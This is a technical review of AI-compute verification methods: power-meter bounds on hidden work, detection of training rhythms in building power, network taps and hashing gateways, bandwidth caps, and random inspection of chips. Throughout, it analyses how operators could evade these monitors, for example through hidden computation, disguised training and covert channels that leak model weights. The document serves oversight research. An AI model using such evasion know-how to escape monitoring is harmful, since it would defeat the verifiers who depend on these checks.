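| s | Uncertainty about the energy of a declared operation, divided by the lowest energy of an undeclared one: (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/c | 2.14 |
| b | Uncertainty about overhead, as the share of capacity that the same energy could power: (Eₘₐₓ − Eₘᵢₙ)/(cM) | 0.26 |
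| γ | Peak speed of the undeclared format divided by that of the declared format | 2 |

### The worst case on an A100

These values assume declared work in 16-bit numbers and undeclared work in 8-bit ones, which an A100 processes twice as fast. To find c, Kimpson and colleagues added growing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the total energy rose. Each extra operation used about 0.53 picojoules. They took the lower confidence limit, 0.51, because a cheaper undeclared operation gives a more cautious bound. Then

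s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14.

For the overhead, they measured the chip's idle power in several states. It ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for measurement error widened the gap between the two to 41.2 watts. The A100's peak 16-bit rate is 312 trillion operations a second, which would use 159 watts at 0.51 picojoules per operation, so b = 41.2/159 ≈ 0.26.

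| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Spare-time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The operator decides how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the worst row, where the two limits meet. They meet at h = (γ − b)/(s + γ) ≈ 42%, where β is 1.16. Above 42%, the spare-time limit is lower, so in this model a power meter adds nothing to what the verifier could work out from the declared work and the chip's published speed. The meter is most useful on a machine that its operator declares to be nearly idle, where it lowers the ceiling from 2.0 to 0.26.

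The value can exceed one because M counts operations at the 16-bit rate, and the machine can perform 8-bit operations at twice that rate. At 42% declared utilisation, 58% of the machine's time is free, which gives 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. If undeclared work could only use 16-bit numbers, c would rise to 0.76 picojoules, γ would fall to 1 and the worst case would be 0.66.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit on the ambiguity, because the formula assumes that declared work, undeclared work and overhead all use the least energy at the same time, which may not be possible for any real combination of jobs. In a separate test on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while total energy stayed within the range for honest work. The worst case for a verifier who has only the meter and the declared format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

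Even the upper limit depends on the ranges Kimpson and colleagues measured. The chip's clock stayed within 3% of one speed throughout their tests of 16-bit work. An operator who can change the clock, and with it the voltage, could widen those ranges and push the limit above 1.16. But the calculation uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds, and with the speeds they actually reached, the limit falls to 0.91. They also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, whose accuracy NVIDIA doesn't specify for the A100, so someone still has to repeat the work with a meter outside the chip.

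If the 1.16 figure also applied to H100s and each of the 9,000 monitored chips in the running example had its own meter, the operator could have hidden up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations over their 243,000 monitored device-days. The 57,000 unmonitored device-days leave room for 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations at 8-bit precision. With power meters alone, the monitored part of the fleet would leave more room for hidden work than the unmonitored part.

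### What further knowledge would buy

A verifier who knows more can narrow the ranges in the formula. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the worst case for a series of additions to what the verifier knows. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| What has to be true | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The meter is accurate and the declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
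| The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips, knows the clock speed and memory arrangement of the original run, and gets the energy per operation right to within 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead never falls to that of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work removes most of the uncertainty about r, because the verifier can measure the energy directly. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, the results agreed to within 2–3%, and they based their assumed gap of 0.05 picojoules on that agreement. They did not test other models, cooling systems or manufacturers. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

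No verifier can meet the clock-speed condition today. Kimpson and colleagues name three possible methods, none of which they consider ready for use: the chip could sign a report of its own clock speed, the data centre could set a fixed clock speed by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's electromagnetic signal. Without the clock speed, the verifier can't tell at what voltage the original work ran, and re-running the work lowers β only to about 1. The lower rows all require this condition, so no verifier can yet reach 0.34, 0.071 or 0.059.

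The drop to 0.071 has a different basis. Work that uses only 0.51 picojoules per operation consists of multiplying zeros, which is useless. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a more realistic case, a layer from a trained language model processing real text, in two configurations. The one that used less energy needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. This is a reasonable example of useful work, but they don't claim that all useful work needs at least that much, and a verifier can't confirm how much energy undeclared work used per operation. A treaty partner who doubts that it used at least 2.53 picojoules should go back to 0.34.

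The last condition is easier to accept. A chip that is busy throughout the period, with data in its memory, can't have the overhead of a chip that hasn't been assigned a task. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 watts to 31.3. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the β of 0.059, and a trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would halve β again, to about 0.03.

For the 9,000 H100s, a β of 0.059 would mean 1.2 × 10²⁴ hidden operations instead of 2.4 × 10²⁵, which would be useful for a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the meter contributes very little to this improvement. Almost all of it comes from knowledge about clocks, re-run work and the nature of the hidden computation.

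### Why both results hold

Gargiulo and Kulp used a different part of the power signal from Kimpson and colleagues. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, so a chip drawing a steady 300 watts would give the same flat recording as one drawing a steady 600 watts. Their classifier also does not use the overall strength of the signal, so it could not have estimated total energy even with a better probe.

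Kimpson and colleagues instead added up all the energy used in a period and discarded its timing. In their formula, two jobs that use the same energy count as identical, even if their power use follows quite different patterns over time. The classifier's accuracy therefore has no bearing on β, and a high β is no reason to doubt the classifier.

The two kinds of evidence can support each other to some extent. Kimpson and colleagues think it highly likely that anyone training a frontier model would use 16-bit numbers. If so, and if a verifier could show that any undeclared work must have been training, the worst case would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. They also suggest that a verifier might learn more from the detailed power record than from the total by modelling how quickly a chip can change its power draw, but nobody has yet worked out how much more.

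Identifying the type of work helps least when the operator has already declared work of that type. If a company declares a small training run, classifying the work as training adds no information, and the verifier still has to rely on the energy total to judge whether the run was larger than declared.

### From one chip to a building

Inspectors are more likely to get a meter on a building's incoming supply than 9,000 sensors inside its servers. The meter records the total power drawn by everything in the building. To see how individual jobs add up, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, 2026) measured the power used by training jobs at a US national laboratory, on servers with four H100s each. Average power grew in proportion to the number of servers, up to sixteen.

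The fluctuations also grew in proportion to the number of servers, because all the chips in a job computed at the same time and then exchanged results at the same time. The power draw of one sixteen-server job swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. If the servers had fluctuated independently, their ups and downs would have partly cancelled out, and sixteen servers would have fluctuated only about four times as much as one.

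Vercellino and colleagues took these readings from sensors in the processors and then simulated a whole facility, so they did not compare their sums with a building's meter. The meter would read considerably higher, since they put computing equipment at no more than 90% of a site's load, with the rest going to cooling, pumps, transformers and backup systems. In the running example, the 10,000 H100s would fill 2,500 such servers, which together can draw 8.8 megawatts at full power. The site would then need at least 9.8 megawatts, including about one megawatt for equipment that does no computing. A 10% error in the verifier's estimate of that megawatt would equal the full draw of 140 H100s.

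The ordinary processors in the same servers are a bigger problem. Each server has two, and Vercellino and colleagues found that each processor drew 64 watts when idle and 339 watts under load. Across 2,500 servers, the difference is almost 1.4 megawatts, which is what nearly 2,000 H100s draw at full power. A verifier with only a building meter would have to count that range as uncertain overhead. Kimpson and colleagues measured overhead on a bare chip and acknowledge that cooling and power conversion would increase b, and therefore β.

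They also offer no version of their formula for more than one chip, and extending it is not trivial. Suppose one A100 is declared fully busy and another is declared idle. With a meter on each, the formula's ceiling on undeclared work is zero for the busy chip, which has no spare time, and 0.26 for the idle one. With one meter for both, the uncertainty about the busy chip's energy also applies to the idle chip, which has plenty of spare time, so the ceiling for the pair rises from 0.26 to 2.0.

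In a real facility the operator decides how to divide thousands of jobs among chips of several types, and the right bound depends on that division. Kimpson and colleagues leave this question open. Until somebody answers it, a verifier should not multiply a β measured on one chip by the number of chips and present the result as a limit for a building with a single meter.

A steady total is also weak evidence that nothing changed inside. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models a data centre that runs inference alongside queued jobs such as training. The model uses records of 98,000 jobs at MIT and 44 million requests to Microsoft's language-model services. Inference gets chips as soon as users need them, and queued jobs fill the gaps. With a moderate mix of the two, total power often varied less than it did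 with either kind of work alone. A verifier who looks at averages over minutes or hours could therefore miss a shift from inference to training, because the extra power used for training offsets the drop in power used for inference. The model leaves out cooling and on-site batteries, which could smooth the total further.

### Training rhythms at the building's meter

Synchronised power fluctuations add up, which may help distinguish training from inference. Inference requests arrive at unrelated times, whereas all the chips in a training run follow one rhythm, typically about one cycle a second. A separate study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), tested whether a verifier could find that rhythm in a whole building's power supply.

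The rhythm drifts, because each step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or when the network is busy. A search for one fixed frequency therefore fails quickly. Kimpson and colleagues instead cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame they measured how strongly power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Their program then picks one frequency per frame so as to maximise

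V = (1/36) × [ΣL − Σ|Δk|].

L is the logarithm of the signal at the chosen frequency relative to the frame's median, so it is large when one rhythm stands out. |Δk| is the number of steps between the frequencies chosen in neighbouring frames, so sudden jumps lower V. A training run produces a strong signal whose frequency drifts slowly, so V is high. The program flags the five-minute period if V exceeds a level that only 1% of periods without a large training run reach.

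With a meter that took 20 readings a second and did no averaging, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. Detection stayed at about 90% or better as long as the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The main training run made up 90% of the computing load in these tests, but the program also found runs that made up only a fifth. The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the verifier still detected 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Most of the other 13% would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched. In a small-scale experiment, however, the disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

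All of the power records came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they devised the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. This matters most for the false alarm rate, because large batches of inference can also have a regular rhythm, as can non-AI programs and the circuits that regulate a chip's power. A verifier would have to record each building's power use during periods that it knows to be free of training and set the threshold from those records.

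Equipment between the chips and the meter can also remove the signal. Grid operators already consider the power swings of large training runs a problem, so a data centre may install energy storage to smooth them out without intending to hide anything. If the storage serves a whole building or row, the verifier can add a second meter between it and the chips. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier has to meter inside the racks too, and loses the advantage of a single meter at the building's edge.

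Finally, the method detects a rhythm but gives little information about the size of the job producing it. That is enough for a site that has promised to do no training. Where the rules allow training below a threshold, Kimpson and colleagues note that the program would also flag permitted runs, and that estimating a run's size would require the total-energy measurement, with the uncertainty that β describes.

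## Network traffic at a data centre's edge and between its machines

Regular swings in a building's power draw can show that many chips are training together, but not which chips or which model. Network traffic can help identify both. Chips in different servers must exchange data to work on one model, and an operator who wants to use the trained model elsewhere has to move it out of the building.

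Engineers call the traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" and the traffic between machines inside it "east-west". North-south traffic includes customers' requests, the model's answers and administrators' commands. East-west traffic is mainly intermediate results that chips exchange while they compute, plus data moving to and from storage.

A verifier can record either kind of traffic with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates how much traffic the taps would have to handle. A unit of 256 H100s answering chatbot requests at full speed produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Sent with the usual formatting, those tokens amount to about 0.77 gigabits a second leaving the unit. The cables connecting the unit to others like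 it can carry 204.8 terabits a second, more than 250,000 times as much.

A verifier can therefore afford to record all traffic at the edge. The 10,000 H100s in the running example would send out about 30 gigabits a second, less than a third of what a typical 100-gigabit link can carry. Cankaya estimated that the equipment would cost about 0.01% as much as the data centre, even after allowing for a hundred times the estimated traffic.

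Recording all traffic inside the building is much harder. Cankaya considers it plausible to fingerprint all storage traffic, which would show which models the chips loaded and which data they read. For traffic between chips, only random sampling looks practical, and Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that the taps process 0.01% of that traffic.

### What stays below a tap

Data centres arrange their chips in levels. Several chips, often eight, share a server, and servers sit in racks. A group of racks linked by especially fast connections forms a pod, and a site may contain many pods.

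Suppose a verifier taps every cable between racks. The taps record data sent from a chip in one rack to a chip in another, whether or not the racks are in the same pod. Data sent between chips in the same rack never reaches a tap.

| Position of the taps | Traffic they record | Traffic they miss |
|---|---|---|
| On the site's outer links | Everything that enters or leaves the site | All exchanges inside the site |
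| Between pods | Exchanges between pods | Exchanges within one pod |
| Between racks | Exchanges between racks, in the same pod or different ones | Exchanges within one rack |
| Between servers | Exchanges between servers | Exchanges between chips in one server |

How much a verifier misses depends on how much computing power fits below the taps. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 of its own AI chips, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one, in which case taps between pods would record none of its traffic. If each of 9,000 chips did as much work as an H100 at 40% utilisation, the pod would reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about 33 days.

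Moving the taps closer to the chips reduces this blind area but makes the taps harder to build. Baker and colleagues expect taps on individual chips to be very difficult, partly because a chip's connections to its memory and to neighbouring chips carry terabytes a second. Connections between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second and use more open designs.

Copper cables are harder to tap than optical fibres. A simple glass splitter can divert some of the light from a fibre, but a tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal and send it on again. NVIDIA sells racks in which copper cables join 72 GPUs, and plans racks with 576. Cankaya thinks one of the larger racks could train what now counts as a frontier model. A verifier would need help from the makers of the switches or the signal-boosting chips to tap the traffic inside these racks.

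Even at the right level, traffic records are hard to interpret when they cover only part of a job or combine several jobs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes measurements from a working cluster used to develop language models. One training job ran across two pods, but traffic counters were available from only one of them. Another job shared a pod with an unrelated six-server job. The pod's switches counted the traffic of both jobs together, so the totals did not show how much belonged to each. The combined traffic varied between about 255 and 627 gigabytes a second within a few seconds.

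### A fingerprint of everything that crosses the edge

Anything an operator sends to its chips or receives from them has to cross the edge of the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway for that position in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026.

The gateway computes hashes of all the traffic that passes through it. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The verifier receives only the hashes and the operator keeps the data, so the verifier can't read customers' conversations or copy the operator's model.

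The checks happen later:

1. The verifier picks a hash and asks the operator to account for it.
2. The operator supplies the original traffic to a secure facility, along with the requests, the model and the settings that it says produced that traffic.
3. The facility recomputes the hash to confirm that this traffic really crossed the edge.
4. The facility re-runs the declared work and compares the result with the traffic.

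Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, the small units in which networks send data, and each packet carries one token. If one request produced 120 tokens and the next produced 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the operator has to reproduce both parts exactly as the site sent them.

The number of packets per hash is a compromise between storage and ease of checking. One hash per packet would let a verifier check very small pieces of work, but 100,000 GPUs would generate about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash a month would take up almost no space, but the facility would have to re-run a month of work to check it. Hashing very few packets at a time would also endanger the operator's secrets. A verifier with one specialised chip could hash likely phrases until one matched, and within a month could guess any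 meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens.

The two sides also have to agree on what "all traffic" means. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, lists options from hashing the whole packet, including the information that networks use to deliver it, to hashing the content alone. Cankaya and colleagues hash only the content. Operators rarely keep the delivery information for long, and nobody could reproduce a hash that included it if one value were missing.

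The operator has to store everything it might later need to produce. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would take at most 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The hashes travel to the verifier through an optical fibre, and a glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that no other information is leaving. The gateway also rewrites some parts of the traffic that could otherwise carry hidden messages. Where this requires random numbers, both sides contribute to them so neither can control the outcome.

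The verifier can check a random sample of hashes instead of every one. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats a missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure by the operator. But if the re-run gives a different result, the operator may have declared something false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, because a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

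### What the gateway takes for granted

The design requires every link between the site and the outside world to pass through a gateway. If one cable were overlooked, the records would be incomplete, and nobody could tell from the records alone. Somebody therefore has to monitor the building physically, a task that Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. Cankaya's system overview calls for continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the building's perimeter.

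The operator must also be able to decrypt the recorded traffic. Operators usually can, because they either work with unencrypted data inside the site or hold the keys. But some NVIDIA hardware can hide the keys even from the machine's owner, to protect customers from the cloud company. An operator that can't recover the keys can't explain its own records. Cankaya considers hiding keys this way an exception among today's frontier AI systems but expects it to become more common.

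Even if all these conditions hold, the gateway constrains the export of results, not computation inside the site, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. An operator could train an undeclared model and keep it on the site's own disks, and the gateway would record the same traffic as if those chips had been idle. The design also doesn't limit hidden information coming in, so a verifier can't rule out that the operator could direct undeclared jobs from outside.

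Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would give the verifier confidence that the chips had no time left for hidden work. This is a form of the compute accounting described earlier, and it fails if much of the chips' capacity is unaccounted for. Suppose verified work accounts for 60% of the 300,000 device-days in the running example. At the peak 16-bit rate, the remaining 120,000 device-days could hold 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a training run at the EU threshold.

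In June 2026 the gateway was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits of a typical edge link. They cite existing devices that do parts of the job at full speed, including taps that the German stock exchange uses to record trades. Nobody has tested whether the complete system would withstand a determined operator.

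### How much could still leave unnoticed

Cankaya and colleagues doubt that any gateway could block every hidden bit. Two estimates of how much hidden data could still get out differ by a factor of 400,000.

The lower figure, about 100 bits a second, comes from Cankaya's study of network taps. It applies to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose outgoing traffic follows strict rules that leave the operator little choice about what to send. Cankaya had no data on what such traffic normally contains, calls the numbers "informed guesses at best", and considers this the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough on their own.

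The gateway paper gives the higher estimate, about 40 megabits a second. This is a worst case in which 200,000 GPUs answer requests at full speed and the operator fully controls the answers. The estimate is so high because re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its original output exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences.

The time needed to send something through this remaining capacity is its size in bits divided by the rate. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.3 terabytes, or 1.04 × 10¹³ bits. At 100 bits a second:

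1.04 × 10¹³ / 100 = 1.04 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 3,300 years.

| What leaves the site | Size | At 100 bits a second | At 40 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-word message | 600 bytes | 48 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
| A 1,000-word report | 6 kilobytes | 8 minutes | About a millisecond |
| A file of changes to a model | 100 megabytes | 93 days | 20 seconds |
| A large model | 1.3 terabytes | 3,300 years | 3 days |

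If the lower estimate is right, the gateway would stop an operator from exporting a large model but not a research finding. An operator that had secretly compared two training methods could send out the name of the better one almost at once. The gateway would therefore do little to enforce a rule on research, even if it worked as designed.

An operator might also keep a hidden model on site and send out only its answers. At 16 to 32 bits per token, 100 bits a second is enough for three to six tokens a second, roughly one slow chatbot conversation. At 40 megabits a second, the hidden answers could amount to 0.3–0.6% of everything the 200,000 GPUs produce. Cankaya uses 0.1% of a cluster's output as a rough threshold for what matters, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Hidden output would exceed that threshold at the higher estimate of 40 megabits a second, but would be far below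 it at the lower estimate of 100 bits a second.

The higher estimate rises with the number of tokens a site sends out. For the 10,000 GPUs in the running example, it would be about 2 megabits a second, and exporting the 1.3-terabyte model at that rate would take 60 days. A site that sent answers at full speed would have no chips free to train a hidden model, though it could export one it had trained earlier.

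Exact re-runs would remove most of the difference between the two estimates. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software, including software DeepSeek released in April 2026, that makes a model's output repeatable on the same hardware. The operator would also have to record details such as which requests the chips processed together. Until a verifier can check answers by re-running them exactly, 40 megabits a second is the safer figure to plan with.

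### Counting bytes between machines

Another approach is to limit the amount of data that groups of machines can exchange, without examining the content. This could prevent large training runs inside a site, which the gateway can't do. Scher and Thiergart base the idea on the fact that large training runs connect thousands of chips, whereas efficient inference needs only dozens or the low hundreds. If low-bandwidth links join groups of that size, each group can still answer requests, but the groups can't efficiently train a model together.

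Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use DeepSeek-R1 to compare the network traffic from training with that from answering requests. When several groups of chips train copies of a model together, each group calculates how the model's parameters should change and shares these changes, called gradients, with the others. DeepSeek-R1's gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes. If the groups exchange them every ten seconds, each group sends and receives about 260 gigabytes a second in total. A group of 72 GPUs that only answers requests needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, because its answers don't depend on the other groups.

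To test the idea on real hardware, Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers, each with two A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They trained two language models across both servers. They also ran inference with a text model, an image generator and a video generator. A small program on each server reported how much data it sent and received.

During training, the servers exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, although one published graph shows an average of about 1. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, so even the lowest training figure was about 100,000 times as high. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their limit between the two, at 1 megabyte a second.

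Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried DiLoCo, a published training method in which groups of chips exchange results much less often. It cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining exchanges still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above the limit, and the monitor flagged them. The result covers only one basic version of one method, and they warn that future methods may need less traffic than the limit allows.

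Some permitted work came close to the limit or exceeded it. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes a second at one request every two seconds, so a busier service might need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit every time. If the link enforced the limit strictly, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts above the limit, or having a trusted server check each model before passing it on.

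### Readings, averages and hourly totals

The prototype measured traffic over three periods, which provide different evidence. The shortest was the 15 seconds between readings. A reading can show high traffic at that moment, but chips often finish an exchange within milliseconds. The L/D formula for snapshots gives a one-second burst at a random time a 7% chance of coinciding with a reading.

Five-minute averages, which combine about twenty readings, reveal sustained traffic but don't show whether it is steady or comes in bursts. The training traffic appeared on the graphs as a flat line at about 2 gigabytes a second, although it consisted of short bursts close to the link's maximum of 12.5. In *SAKURAONE*, readings a minute apart similarly smoothed out bursts that lasted less than a second. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second on the five-minute average, a single burst of up to 300 megabytes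 could pass without an alert.

The measure covering the longest period was a running total, with an alert if the servers exchanged more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Like the cumulative counters in chips, it includes bursts that fall between readings. It is also the strictest of the three for continuous traffic. A link that carried just under 1 megabyte a second would exceed the limit after about 33 minutes. Image generation would exceed it in 48 minutes if it stayed at its peak rate, so this limit could also produce false alarms.

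The hourly limit allows 1.44 terabytes in a 30-day month, enough for about one uncompressed exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients. Ordinary training would exchange them every few seconds. The limit restricts small models much less. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 16 gigabytes of gradients, which the servers could exchange every eight hours. A verifier therefore has to decide how small a model it cares about when choosing an hourly limit.

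A bandwidth limit that the network enforces doesn't depend on when readings are taken, because the link can never carry more than the permitted rate. An operator could still train a model, but only very slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow large training runs by a factor of perhaps 100, which they consider prohibitive.

### From four GPUs to a data centre

The prototype monitored each server's main Ethernet port and internal PCIe connections, but not any other network ports or the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines. That was enough for an experiment in which Sarbakysh and Moskvin knew where the traffic went. In an inspection, low readings on the main ports would not rule out heavy traffic elsewhere.

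The monitoring software also ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their version as "trivially spoofable". Physical inspection is a more robust alternative. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors check the cables between pods and then use cameras to make sure nobody adds more. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has also prototyped a limiter that runs on separate network processors.

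With four GPUs and small models, the experiment couldn't reproduce the traffic of a large inference service. The text model ran entirely on one server, so the link between the servers didn't carry the exchanges within a single copy of a model. Commercial services often spread one copy over many servers. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek generated text on groups of 18 servers, with 144 GPUs in each group. A limit of 1 megabyte a second between individual servers could cripple such a service, so the verifier would have to apply the limit around each group.

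The operator could then train models freely inside a group. This may be acceptable for a group of 144 GPUs, because 144 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while a pod of 9,000 would need about 33 days. The limit is therefore useful only while efficient inference needs far fewer chips than large-scale training. Racks with 576 GPUs would weaken it, because more computing power would be inside each rack, where the limit does not apply.

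Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with. A model produces many answers, a scoring process rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the computation is inference, used to produce the answers, and only a small part resembles the training that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. The traffic may therefore look like that of a permitted service much of the time. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters also need less traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither reinforcement learning nor these methods, so their results apply to training that updates the whole model and give little indication of how much an operator could improve an existing model within the limits.

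## Random inspection of chips that keep logs

If each chip logs its own work, a verifier can inspect a few hundred randomly chosen chips and draw conclusions about thousands of others. A power meter or network tap, by contrast, provides evidence only about the chips or cables it covers.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed this approach for enforcing rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights they hold in memory, and the operator would keep records explaining how training produced those weights. Governments would keep a directory of who owns each chip, and the verifier would use it to choose a sample to inspect. Shavit assumes that an operator would break the rules only if it could still appear compliant, so a good chance of exposure may be enough to deter it.

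### One snapshot from chip to verdict

Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the model, called a shard. Suppose chip 4,172 is one of these chips.

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the shard to storage that the operator controls. The operator can't prepare for a moment it can't predict.
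2. The firmware computes a hash of the shard and saves it in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to.
3. The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of these records.
4. The verifier draws chip 4,172 for inspection. An inspector checks its serial number, reads the logged hash and looks for signs of tampering.
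5. The operator supplies the shard and the transcript to a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks them against the hashes, starts from a checkpoint before the snapshot, repeats the training steps up to it and compares the result with the shard.
6. If they match, the cluster tests whether the run broke a rule, for instance by adding up its computation. It tells the verifier only whether the operator passed or failed.

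The match in step 5 only has to be approximate, because tiny differences between chips make repeated training runs diverge. A failure to match leads to an investigation, and Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

A snapshot may also come too early to show a violation. If the rule limits training to H FLOP, a snapshot taken before a run reaches H looks the same whether or not the run later exceeds H. Shavit's calculations therefore cover only runs of at least 2H. A verifier can compensate by setting H to half the real limit.

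### What researchers have built and revised

Most of the later experiments concern the transcript. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for checks that take less computing than repeating the training. Their checks rely on the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just trained on. If the transcript is accurate, this advantage should peak at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the data. In tests on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are small language models, their methods caught all the attacks then known from earlier research and added as little as 1.3% to the computing required. However, Choi and colleagues call the methods "not provably robust" and expect them to miss a transcript that misstates only a few data points.

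*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combined statistical checks on the training record with re-running randomly chosen segments. The statistical checks could not reliably distinguish invented runs from real ones, so the verifier had to re-run segments to catch them. If a share s of the segments is invented and the verifier re-runs k of them, the probability of detection is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. This bound roughly matched the measurements. The largest models in these tests had about 500,000 parameters, less than a millionth of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion.

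On-chip logging is less developed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it is one to five years away, though they think it may be worth attempting on existing chips. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in finished hardware, so fixing them could require replacing millions of chips.

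Cankaya therefore moves the logging from the chip to network taps, and the verifier samples the taps' hashes instead of chips. Three independently built computers then re-run the sampled work, and their outputs must agree before any result leaves the room. One computer is part of a system the operator trusts, another is part of a system the verifier trusts, and the last is part of a third party's system. The processors that re-run the work never receive the result the operator claimed, so they can't copy it.

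Exact re-runs of inference would remove the need for a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact re-runs on NVIDIA hardware with no loss of speed, provided the software avoids one class of operations and the operator records how it ran the model.

### How many chips to inspect

The same arithmetic applies whether a verifier samples chips, hashes or training segments. Let N be the number of chips on the list, d the number whose logs contain evidence of a violation, and n the number the verifier inspects. Assume for now that inspectors always recognise the evidence. They miss the violation only if all n chips come from the N − d others:

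chance of missing = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The ratio equals a product of n fractions:

(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × …

The first fraction is the chance that the first chip drawn has no evidence of a violation. Each draw then leaves one fewer such chip and one fewer chip overall. If n is small compared with N, the fractions barely change, and the product is approximately (1 − d/N)^n.

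In the running example, where 100 of 10,000 chips are in violation, 294 inspections have a 95.02% chance of detecting the violation. The approximation gives 299 inspections.

| Violating chips among 10,000 | Inspections for 95% detection | By the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 | 299 |
| 50 | 581 | 598 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 29,956 |

The approximation allows the verifier to draw the same chip twice, so the last row lists more inspections than there are chips.

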